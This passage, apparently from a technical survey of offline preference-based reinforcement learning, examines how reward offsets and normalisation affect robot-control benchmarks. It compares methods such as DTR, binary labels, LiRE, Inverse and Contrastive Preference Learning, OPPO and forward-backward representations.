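Transformer reward models have another problem that no single m can fix. If the reward can depend on earlier steps, the model can learn a pattern that depends only on position within the segment, such as a higher reward at step 10 than at step 150. When the model gives each position the same weight in both segments, this pattern adds the same total to each and cancels, just as a constant does.

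Tu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they relabelled a 712-step hopper recording with a transformer trained on 200-step segments. The reward rose and fell every 200 steps during the first 600 steps. They explain that a transformer cannot handle sequence positions absent from its training data, so people cut long recordings into 200-step pieces, which produces the cycle. The simple network's rewards followed the robot's jumps, landings and final fall much more closely. Subtracting an average from the transformer's rewards would not have removed the cycle.

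### Normalising each model in an ensemble

Tu and colleagues also provide the most detailed test of normalisation. Their method, DTR, trains three reward models on 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons. Each model has a tanh output, and training stops once the model predicts more than 96.8% of the training labels correctly, so the stopping rule helps to determine the scale. They then normalise each model's rewards separately and average the results:

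r̂ = mean(Norm(r̂₁), Norm(r̂₂), Norm(r̂₃))

The formula doesn't specify whether Norm subtracts the mean, the minimum or something else. The method normalises rewards before averaging them because normalising the averaged reward magnified errors along with real differences, particularly where the model overestimated a reward.

Rescaling alone cannot make the errors larger relative to the real differences, since it multiplies both by the same factor. But the order of normalising and averaging matters. Normalising each model's rewards before averaging gives the models equal weight and shrinks the averaged rewards when the models disagree. If the rewards from each of three models have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between any two models is ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + 2ρ)/3. At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 0.82, whereas normalising after averaging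 would always restore it to 1.

The order of normalising and averaging also affects whether ending an episode looks better or worse than continuing. Suppose each model's rewards are normalised before they are averaged. If Norm is min-max to [0, 1] and the three models disagree about which step is the worst, the lowest average is above zero, so ending, which earns zero, is worse than every recorded step. If Norm is min-max to [−1, 0] and the models disagree about which step is the best, the highest average is below zero, so ending is better than every recorded step.

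DTR's policy combines a decision transformer with a value function whose influence grows during training. Tu and colleagues tested normalisation both with this growing weight and with a fixed one:

| Dataset | Fixed weight, raw | Fixed weight, normalised | Growing weight, raw | Growing weight, normalised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper medium | 81.3 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 90.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 84.5 | 95.6 | 88.2 | 92.5 |
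| Hopper medium-expert | 109.4 | 100.8 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| Walker2d medium | 80.1 | 84.8 | 80.1 | 86.6 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 79.3 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 109.5 | 108.4 | 109.7 | 109.7 |
| Halfcheetah medium | 42.7 | 43.0 | 40.8 | 43.6 |
| Halfcheetah medium-replay | 39.9 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Halfcheetah medium-expert | 78.2 | 87.6 | 83.9 | 91.9 |
| Average | 78.3 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 82.9 |

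Normalisation raised the average by 1.3 points with the fixed weight and by 2.6 points with the growing weight. Both gains are small for five training runs per dataset, and the fixed-weight version lost 14 points on walker2d medium-replay.

Normalisation helped less on hopper and walker2d, where episodes can end early, than on halfcheetah, where an offset cannot change the best behaviour. The average gain on the six hopper and walker2d datasets was 0.4 points with the fixed weight and 2.1 with the growing one, compared with 3.1 and 3.6 on halfcheetah. If normalisation helped by correcting a harmful offset, hopper and walker2d should have gained the most. Most of the halfcheetah gain comes from a single dataset, so the difference between the groups means little. But the results don't suggest that correcting the offset was the main benefit, and a more suitable scale is a simpler explanation.

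Tu and colleagues, citing Gao and colleagues, say that direct normalisation increases uncertainty and makes performance more variable. In discussing their main results, Gao and colleagues say only that normalisation can change performance substantially. Tu and colleagues' own training curves were steadier with ensemble normalisation than with the alternatives, and the typical standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.3 points with the fixed weight and from 2.3 to 1.2 with the growing one. So normalisation doesn't always increase variance, although these figures come from the ensemble version.

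They then added ensemble normalisation to the two baselines from Yuan and colleagues. IQL's average score rose from 73.3 to 74.2, and TD3+BC's from 51.9 to 64.1. TD3+BC's gain is the best hint in these experiments that the offset matters, because TD3+BC already corrects for most of the effect of scale. If Norm subtracts the mean, it would also remove the common part of the values, which otherwise weakens TD3+BC's response to reward. But the baseline scores come from the earlier benchmark, and the normalised versions may also benefit from averaging three reward models or from different code.

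Normalising the benchmark's true rewards made DTR significantly worse on average over the nine datasets. Tu and colleagues think it made the value estimates inaccurate. It may instead have removed useful information about episodes ending. Subtracting the average from hopper's true rewards offsets their bonus for staying up, so a fall, which ends the episode, becomes as good as an average step. Halfcheetah's true rewards contain no such information, so per-task scores could help separate the two explanations, but the published comparison shows only the average.

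The offset can also affect DTR through its target returns. Tu and colleagues give the decision transformer five targets, from half to twice the best return in the dataset, then take the action with the highest estimated value. For the two hopper recordings, the unnormalised targets range from 250 to 1,000. An offset of −0.5 makes the best return zero, so all five targets become zero and the policy loses the variety they are meant to provide.

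### Skipping the reward model

The raters' choices can also serve as rewards without a fitted model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, give every step of the chosen segment a reward of +1 and every step of the rejected segment −1. The offline algorithm trains only on the labelled segments. They prove that these labels fit the choices as well as possible if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair occurs twice. The proof is simple because, without shared steps, each pair of segments can have the largest reward difference that the bounds allow.

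The Bradley-Terry fit determines only the difference between the two labels, so 2 and 0, or 0 and −2, would explain the choices as well as +1 and −1. Ending an episode, which gives a reward of 0, is as bad as a rejected step under the first pair, as good as a chosen step under the second, and exactly halfway between them under +1 and −1. Since each comparison has one winner and one loser of equal length, the +1 and −1 labels also have zero mean and unit variance. Binary labelling therefore standardises the rewards without a separate normalisation step.

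An algorithm that sees many similar steps will average their labels. If a kind of behaviour wins a share q of its comparisons, its average label is 2q − 1, which is positive only if it wins more than half. In medium-expert data with consistent labels, a segment from the half-trained policy loses to every expert segment and wins about half its comparisons with other half-trained ones, so its win rate is about 25% and its average label is about −0.5. The same behaviour in the medium dataset would average zero. A robot that can only match the half-trained policy therefore gets a higher return in the medium-expert case by falling and ending the episode, only because the dataset also contains an expert.

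Xu and colleagues tested binary labels against a standard reward model, using noisy scripted comparisons of 20-step segments:

| Datasets | True rewards | Binary labels | Reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, average of three | 83.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| Walker2d, average of three | 89.3 | 64.9 | 54.0 |
| Halfcheetah, average of three | 82.6 | 76.6 | 67.1 |
| All nine, total | 764.7 | 586.9 | 506.0 |

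Binary labels did better than the reward model overall, by about 9 points per dataset. On hopper and walker2d medium-expert, they nearly matched the true rewards, which suggests that the negative rewards for the half-trained gait did little harm when there was expert behaviour to copy. But the reward model did better on the medium datasets of both tasks, by 7 and 9 points. On hopper medium-replay, binary labels scored 29 and the reward model 24, compared with 94 for the true rewards.

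As with DTR, the advantage was about as large on halfcheetah as on the tasks where episodes can end early, so a better zero point is unlikely to explain most of it. Binary labels put a much wider gap between chosen and rejected segments than the reward model does, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the labels preserve more information. But multiplying the reward model's outputs by ten would also widen the gap, without adding any information. Ruling out scale would require comparing the binary labels with a reward model whose outputs had the same mean and variance.

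### A score function that fixes the zero

Choi and colleagues changed the preference model itself. Their method, LiRE, asks raters the usual questions but arranges the answers into ranked lists, and it replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry model with a plain ratio:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) = R̂(σ¹) / (R̂(σ¹) + R̂(σ⁰))

For this to be a probability, the rewards must be positive, so LiRE sets each step's reward to 1 + tanh(f), where f is the network's output. Every reward then lies between 0 and 2.

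This swaps the roles of offset and scale, because doubling all the rewards leaves the ratio unchanged but adding a constant changes it. If two 25-step segments have totals of 30 and 10, the model predicts that raters choose the first segment 75% of the time. Adding 0.4 to every step makes the totals 40 and 20 and lowers the prediction to 67%. Comparisons of equal-length segments can therefore determine the offset under this model. Choi and colleagues note that fitting the ratio amounts to taking the exponential of the total that a Bradley-Terry model would learn. Adding an offset c to each of n steps then multiplies the result by a positive factor, since exp(R + cn) = exp(cn) · exp(R), and this cannot change which behaviour is best.

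However, the zero comes from the formula, not from raters' judgments about endings. Under this formula, raters would never choose a segment with a total of zero over one with a positive total. When the labels are consistent, the rewards of the worst segments approach zero, so ending the episode becomes about as bad as the worst behaviour that raters saw. The effect is close to that of min-max scaling to [0, 1]. It would encourage a hopper to stay upright, but also a robot to put off reaching a goal that ends the episode.

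The ratio also makes the rewards less flat. If raters choose one 25-step segment over another 90% of the time, the segments' Bradley-Terry rewards differ by an average of 0.088 per step. Under the ratio, the better segment's total must be nine times the other's, so if the better one averages 1 per step, the worse one averages 0.11. The ratio also separates very good behaviour from good more than it separates good from bad. Segments with Bradley-Terry totals of 0, 1 and 2 have totals proportional to 1, 2.7 and 7.4 under the ratio.

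Choi and colleagues tested both formulas on robot-arm tasks with 500 scripted comparisons. The success rates for a simple reward model without ranked lists were, in per cent:

| Score function | Button press | Closing a box | Turning a dial | Pulling a lever |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exponential (Bradley-Terry) | 10 | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| Plain ratio | 37 | 11 | 77 | 70 |

When ranked lists were also used, the ratio raised success from 23% to 52% on the box task, from 66% to 79% on the dial and from 58% to 96% on the lever. In a small trial with 200 comparisons judged by one of the researchers, the ratio raised success on a button task from 78% to 91% with ranked lists. Without ranked lists, success rose only from 38% to 43%, and the ratio's result had a standard deviation of 26 points.

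These gains are larger than those normalisation produced for DTR. Episodes in these tasks normally run for a fixed number of steps, so the gains don't come from assigning a better value to ending an episode. Choi and colleagues built new datasets to avoid the survival instinct. These datasets give a fairer test of how well a reward model ranks behaviour, but they don't test how the offset affects episode endings.

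### Has anyone varied only the offset?

None of these experiments changes the offset of learned rewards and nothing else:

| Comparison | What changes together | Can episodes end early? |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, with and without Norm | scale, weighting of the models and possibly offset | On six of nine datasets |
| Gao and colleagues, with and without ReLU | offset, scale and all distinctions below zero | Yes |
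| Xu and colleagues, labels or reward model | offset, scale and the way credit is shared between steps | On six of nine datasets |
| Choi and colleagues, ratio or exponential | offset, scale and the spacing of good and bad behaviour | No |

Sun and colleagues varied only the offset on tasks where falls end the episode, and scores changed considerably, but they used the benchmark's true rewards. Shin and colleagues compared two constant rewards, which contain no preferences. The closest evidence for rewards learned from human choices is the deterioration that Gao and colleagues saw. It supports the theory that negative rewards are dangerous on hopper and walker2d, but doesn't show how far below zero the rewards have to be.

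The evidence for normalising is therefore mostly about scale. Rescaling flat rewards to a range the algorithm can use often helps a little and occasionally hurts. The choice of the offset m has much less experimental support. The dataset's average, minimum and maximum are all convenient choices, but none is an estimate of what a fall or a reached goal is worth.

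## Can the constant be measured or avoided instead of chosen?

Raters could determine the reward's zero point by comparing behavior with shutting down. Suppose a rater watches ten steps of hopping and decides whether the robot should do this and then shut down, or shut down now. Shutting down earns nothing, so under the Bradley-Terry model the difference in partial return is the clip's learned total plus ten times the offset c. If the learned rewards in the clip sum to 2 and raters split evenly, then 2 + 10c = 0 and c = −0.2. If 75% of them choose the ten steps, then 2 + 10c = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and c ≈ −0.09.

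The usual loss works on these answers unchanged. Comparing a clip of n steps with an empty segment, which has no steps, gives the output bias a gradient of (P − y)n/τ instead of zero. Comparing a 100-step clip with a 60-step clip gives the same expression with 40 in place of n.

Estimating a single constant doesn't take many labels. When the answers split almost evenly, 100 of them give the log-odds with a standard error of 0.2. With 10-step clips, that is an error of 0.02 per step in c, about as large as the 0.022 reward difference between hopping and stumbling in the earlier example. With 100-step clips, the error is 0.002.

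Longer clips will often produce one-sided answers, which are also informative. If 100 out of 100 raters choose 100 steps of steady hopping over shutting down, the true share is very likely above 97%, which puts the clip's total reward above ln(97/3) ≈ 3.5, or more than 0.035 per step. On hopper, most of the information the algorithm needs is that steady hopping has a positive reward.

### Do raters add up reward over time?

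These calculations assume that raters add up reward over a clip, so a longer stretch of good behavior scores higher. People who judge a clip's overall quality may instead respond to something like its average reward per step. An offset of c adds c to both clips' averages, so it cancels again, even if the clips have different lengths.

Fitting the usual model to such answers would give a misleading offset c. If 100 steps and 60 steps of the same gait look equally good, and the learned reward is 0.5 per step, then 50 + 100c = 30 + 60c, so c = −0.5 and the gait's reward becomes zero. Pairs of stumbling clips with a learned reward of 0.4 per step would give c = −0.4. Researchers could test whether raters add up reward by comparing the offsets fitted to different gaits, which should match if they do.

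The question's wording also has to specify what happens after the clip. If a robot stumbles for ten steps, a rater who expects it to recover may want it to continue even if the stumbling itself is worse than nothing, and the fitted offset will then be too high. A robot that shuts down standing is also in a better position than one that shuts down lying on the ground. By convention, both get zero reward after termination, so the reward for the last step has to include the penalty for falling. Raters would need to see clips that end in falls to provide that information.

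Offline RL researchers can't answer these questions with the human labels they commonly reuse, because the two segments in each comparison are equally long. Skalse and colleagues allowed empty segments in a proof, and Knox and colleagues used a program to judge padded segments.

Absolute ratings could also set the constant. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse data in which each recording has one score, equal in expectation to its true return. They fit step rewards by minimizing the squared difference between the score and the sum of the rewards. Adding 0.06 to the reward at every step would shift the predicted score of a 1,000-step recording by 60, so the scores determine the offset.

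People's ratings rarely have a meaningful zero. But if a score equals the return plus an unknown constant, recordings of different lengths can still distinguish the constant from the return. For example, if the same gait gets a 3 for 200 steps and a 7 for 1,000 steps, each step is worth 0.005 and the constant is 2. If both recordings get a 7, the raters are probably judging average quality, and the scores don't determine the reward's offset. People were also less consistent when they gave scores, which led Christiano and colleagues to use comparisons.

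For tasks of fixed length, Ren and Xie find little reason to prefer scores to comparisons. In their guarantee, the number of scored recordings needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the episode length, and so does the number of comparisons, to leading order. The extra information in a score becomes valuable when episodes can end early.

### Worst cases and the free constant

Some theoretical work handles uncertainty about the reward through pessimism. The learner considers every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, evaluates each policy under the reward function least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

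Choosing the policy with the best worst-case return fails if the offset is free. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers every return but does not change how well the rewards fit comparisons between segments of equal length. Since the constant can be arbitrarily large, every policy has a worst-case return of minus infinity, and the criterion cannot distinguish between them.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) solves this by subtracting the return of a reference policy:

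maximize over π: min over r of [J_r(π) − J_r(μ_ref)]

Here J_r(π) is the return of policy π under the reward function r, and μ_ref is the reference distribution of trajectories. Suppose all episodes last 10 steps, and a policy earns 12 while the reference earns 10. An offset of −5 per step changes the returns to −38 and −40, but the difference is still 2. According to the paper, comparisons limit the uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories' rewards, but not about the reward of a single one. Tu and colleagues use the same subtraction in the theory behind their method and call the reference essential for the same reason.

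Subtracting the reference does not change how any one reward function ranks policies. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to drop the baseline term when building its set of near-optimal policies. The subtraction does matter when the learner searches for the worst reward function, because it stops the offset from dominating the search.

The offset c cancels completely only if the policy and the reference have the same discounted length L. Otherwise a term c(L_π − L_ref) remains. Suppose the reference falls after 60 steps, so its discounted length is 45 at γ = 0.99, while a policy that hops steadily has a length of 100. The remaining term is 55c. If c can be any number, the steady policy's worst-case score is again minus infinity. If c can only lie between −0.06 and 0.06, the worst case lowers its score by 3.3, more than the 2.2 it gains by hopping well.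 Its score is then −1.1, while copying the reference scores 0, so the pessimistic learner would copy the reference and fall too.

The theory uses comparisons between whole trajectories, which partly protects it from this problem. If raters compare whole episodes of different lengths, their labels limit the values c can take. This protection is lost when raters compare segments of equal length.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) instead restricts the reward function to a weighted sum of known features. In its analysis, the best-fitting weights converge to the true ones, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A pessimistic version does better if the data cover suitable behaviour.

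Their set of plausible weights is an ellipsoid around the fitted ones, narrow for features that often differed between the compared trajectories and wide for those that seldom did. If one feature equals 1 at every step, its weight is the offset, and equal-length segments never differ in that feature. In Yang and colleagues' restatement of the bound, an added constant λ keeps the ellipsoid finite in such directions. The formula implies that the limit on the offset comes from λ and the proof's assumptions rather than the labels, so it never shrinks below a fixed value, however many labels there are.

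Ren and Xie keep all candidate rewards between 0 and 1 and give every episode the same number of steps, H, with a value of zero after the last one. They note that comparisons can't reveal a shift common to all trajectory returns, but that such shifts "do not affect policy optimization". This is true in their setting because adding c to every reward adds cH to every policy's return. The range from 0 to 1 limits the offset but doesn't determine it, since learned rewards between 0.4 and 0.5 could all move down by as much as 0.4 or up by as much as 0.5.

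Their algorithm for comparisons contains a similar subtraction, although it has no explicit reference policy. It scores a policy by the value of its actions minus the value of the recorded actions in the same states. With h steps left, an offset of c per step adds ch to the value of every action, so the subtraction cancels it.

In this framework, one could model a hopper's fall by filling the rest of the H steps with an absorbing state. The offset is still harmless if it is also added to the absorbing steps. If those steps keep a reward of zero while rewards before termination lie between 0 and 1, no step before termination can be worse than having ended. Like min-max scaling to [0, 1], this suits hopper but not a task that ends at a goal.

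### Rewards hidden in the value function

Several methods train a policy from comparisons without writing a reward column at all. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) has one network fewer than the standard pipeline because it works out the reward from the value estimates. The bootstrapped target normally gives Q from a reward. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

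The method puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains Q to predict the raters' choices, while also moving Q towards the values of the best policy.

The choice-prediction loss is the same for every offset, so the comparisons still leave the offset open. The method therefore adds a penalty on the squared implied reward, and this penalty alone determines the offset. With a constant c added to each reward r, the sum of the squares of r + c is smallest when c is minus the average of r, so even a tiny penalty sets the average reward to zero. The standardising recipe also sets the average to zero, which makes ending the episode as good as an average step.

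In the earlier example with two hopper recordings, that choice made falling immediately better than a slightly uneven gait. The penalty also keeps the scale finite when the labels are consistent, but the size of the rewards then depends on the penalty's weight, which the researchers choose.

On robotics benchmarks, *Inverse Preference Learning* was competitive with methods that use two to ten times as many parameters. Preference Transformer, whose rewards Kim and colleagues passed to IQL, has 2.9 million parameters. But the implied reward in *Inverse Preference Learning* changes along with Q, which sometimes makes training less stable than with a fixed reward.

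### Probabilities that sum to one

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) assumes that raters judge decisions by their advantage, as in the regret model, and links each action's advantage to its probability under the best policy:

A(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

where α is a positive constant. This relation holds when the policy also gets a bonus for randomness. The method replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with α log π and adjusts the policy directly until it predicts the choices.

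The probabilities in each state must sum to one, which fixes a separate constant for every state. If two actions have raw scores of 0 and −2 at α = 1, the policy chooses them 88% and 12% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores gives the same probabilities. The method also never estimates the value of a next state, so the absorbing state's value doesn't matter.

However, the data contain only some of the possible actions. If the recorded actions in two segments have total log-probabilities of −1 and −3, the predicted choice is the same as for −11 and −13. The sum-to-one rule allows both, because the remaining probability can go to unrecorded actions. The constant is therefore still undetermined, and it now affects how much probability the policy gives to those actions. The method needs a conservative regulariser, an added term that favours policies under which recorded actions remain likely.

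Tying advantage to probability can also distort comparisons between states. In a state with four equally good actions, each has a probability of 25% and a log-probability of −1.39. A segment of ten such steps totals −13.9, while a segment of ten steps with only one sensible action each totals about zero. Neither segment contains a mistake, but at α = 0.1 the model predicts that 80% of raters prefer the second. The loss also uses only the labelled segments, so the rest of the dataset can help only indirectly, for example through imitation.

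### A policy that takes a description instead of a reward

Kang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Reward* that a single number per step may convey too little of what people want, and that a policy may exploit errors in a badly calibrated reward. Their method, OPPO, uses no reward. It first trains a network to compress each recorded trajectory into a short list of numbers, called the context, and a policy to reproduce the trajectory from its context. It then searches for a context close to those of preferred trajectories and far from those of rejected ones, and the final policy acts with that context.

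OPPO uses no rewards or value estimates, so a reward offset cannot affect it. The robot falls if the chosen context describes behaviour in which it falls. But without value estimates, OPPO provides no direct way to determine that the start of one recording followed by the end of another would be better than either recording alone.

Kang and colleagues report that OPPO beat offline algorithms trained with learned rewards and even with true ones. Yang and colleagues later compared it with two relabelling methods on data from an exploring agent that had no particular task, with 2,000 scripted comparisons of 200-step segments. OPPO did worse than the method of Shin and colleagues in all four groups of tasks, but better than the method of Choi and colleagues on the walker and the quadruped. In the table, both relabelling methods use IQL, and each score averages four tasks with a maximum return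 of about 1,000:

| Robot | OPPO | Relabelling, Shin and colleagues | Relabelling, Choi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheetah | 251 | 276 | 313 | 622 |
| Walker | 247 | 254 | 233 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 569 | 631 | 379 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 24 | 337 | 102 | 571 |

(The paper lists OPPO's average for the cheetah as 201, but the four task scores average 251.) Shin and colleagues' method had an advantage because it could choose which pairs to label, but the gap in the maze is still large. An exploring agent rarely travels straight to a goal, so there may be no single good recording for OPPO to reproduce.

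These results don't measure the benefit of avoiding the offset, because every recording lasts 1,000 steps and so an offset can't change which behaviour is best. Yang and colleagues avoided the D4RL datasets because of the survival instinct, and so also avoided falls that end an episode.

### Do the 2026 methods still relabel?

Yang and colleagues don't. Their method first learns, without any rewards, where each action leads. One network, F, summarises the states that the robot will visit after an action, and another, B, summarises what each state is like. The product of the two estimates how often the robot will visit a state, with later visits counting for less. Value is the sum of visits times rewards, so a list of numbers z that describes the task is enough to calculate it:

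Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

The method then uses comparisons to determine z. It averages B over each segment and turns z towards the averages of preferred segments and away from those of rejected ones, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between z and each average. After every update, it rescales z to a fixed length. This fixes the scale, since noisier raters can then change only the direction of z.

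Nothing in the training procedure sets the offset directly, but the fixed length of z probably keeps it small. An offset would be a part of z that raises both segments' scores about equally, which would use up some of the length and leave less to tell the segments apart. Training also makes the features in B roughly uncorrelated and equally large over the dataset, and under those conditions a z without this part gives an average reward of zero. As with the squared penalty in *Inverse Preference Learning*, the zero point ends up near an average step. The loss bootstraps from the next state at every transition, so using the method on hopper would need an extra rule for falls.

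Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of relabelling by putting a standard Bradley-Terry reward model into their own system. This version scored 537 on the cheetah tasks and 714 on the quadruped, compared with 622 and 847 for the direct method. They found that the fitted rewards bunched in the middle of the range and matched the true rewards poorly.

An offset could add to the problem. The system calculates z by averaging B times the reward, so a constant in the reward pulls z towards a direction unrelated to the task. The reward in the two hopper recordings averages 0.491, with a standard deviation of 0.029. If the features can represent both the constant and the variation around it, the constant part of z would be about 17 times as long as the rest. Yang and colleagues could test this by subtracting the average reward before calculating z.

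The method's advantage over relabelling nearly disappears on a button-pressing task with 200 human comparisons, where the method succeeded 71% of the time and the relabelling method of Choi and colleagues succeeded 70%. It did far better than relabelling on two pen-turning datasets, but the human labels there contradict the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs, so those scores are weak evidence of how well either method uses preferences. The method also needs about 20 hours of pre-training for each robot, and it rarely reached the maze goal that the exploring agent had seldom visited.

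*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model but uses it to score new experience as the robot practises a new task online, instead of relabelling a fixed dataset of that task. It trains the model on 100 human comparisons for each of a few source tasks, then transfers it to the new task, which has no human labels. The method generates labels for the new task by matching pairs of clips to similar pairs from the source tasks.

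In one method, the reward model scores a whole segment of H steps at once, and each step's reward is the score of the most recent H steps. This largely avoids the small differences between steps that ordinary relabelled rewards have. If raters prefer one kind of behaviour over another 90% of the time, its reward is 2.20 higher at every step, whereas spreading that difference over 100 steps would give 0.022 per step.

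The offset is also harder to measure in this model, because a constant enters each segment's score once, whatever the segment's length, and so cancels even when one segment is longer than the other. The network also averages over the steps before scoring them, which discards the length. Only a comparison with shutting down could determine the constant, and only if researchers fixed the score of an empty segment at zero. The labels generated for the new task compare segments in the usual way, so they can't correct an offset carried over from the source tasks.
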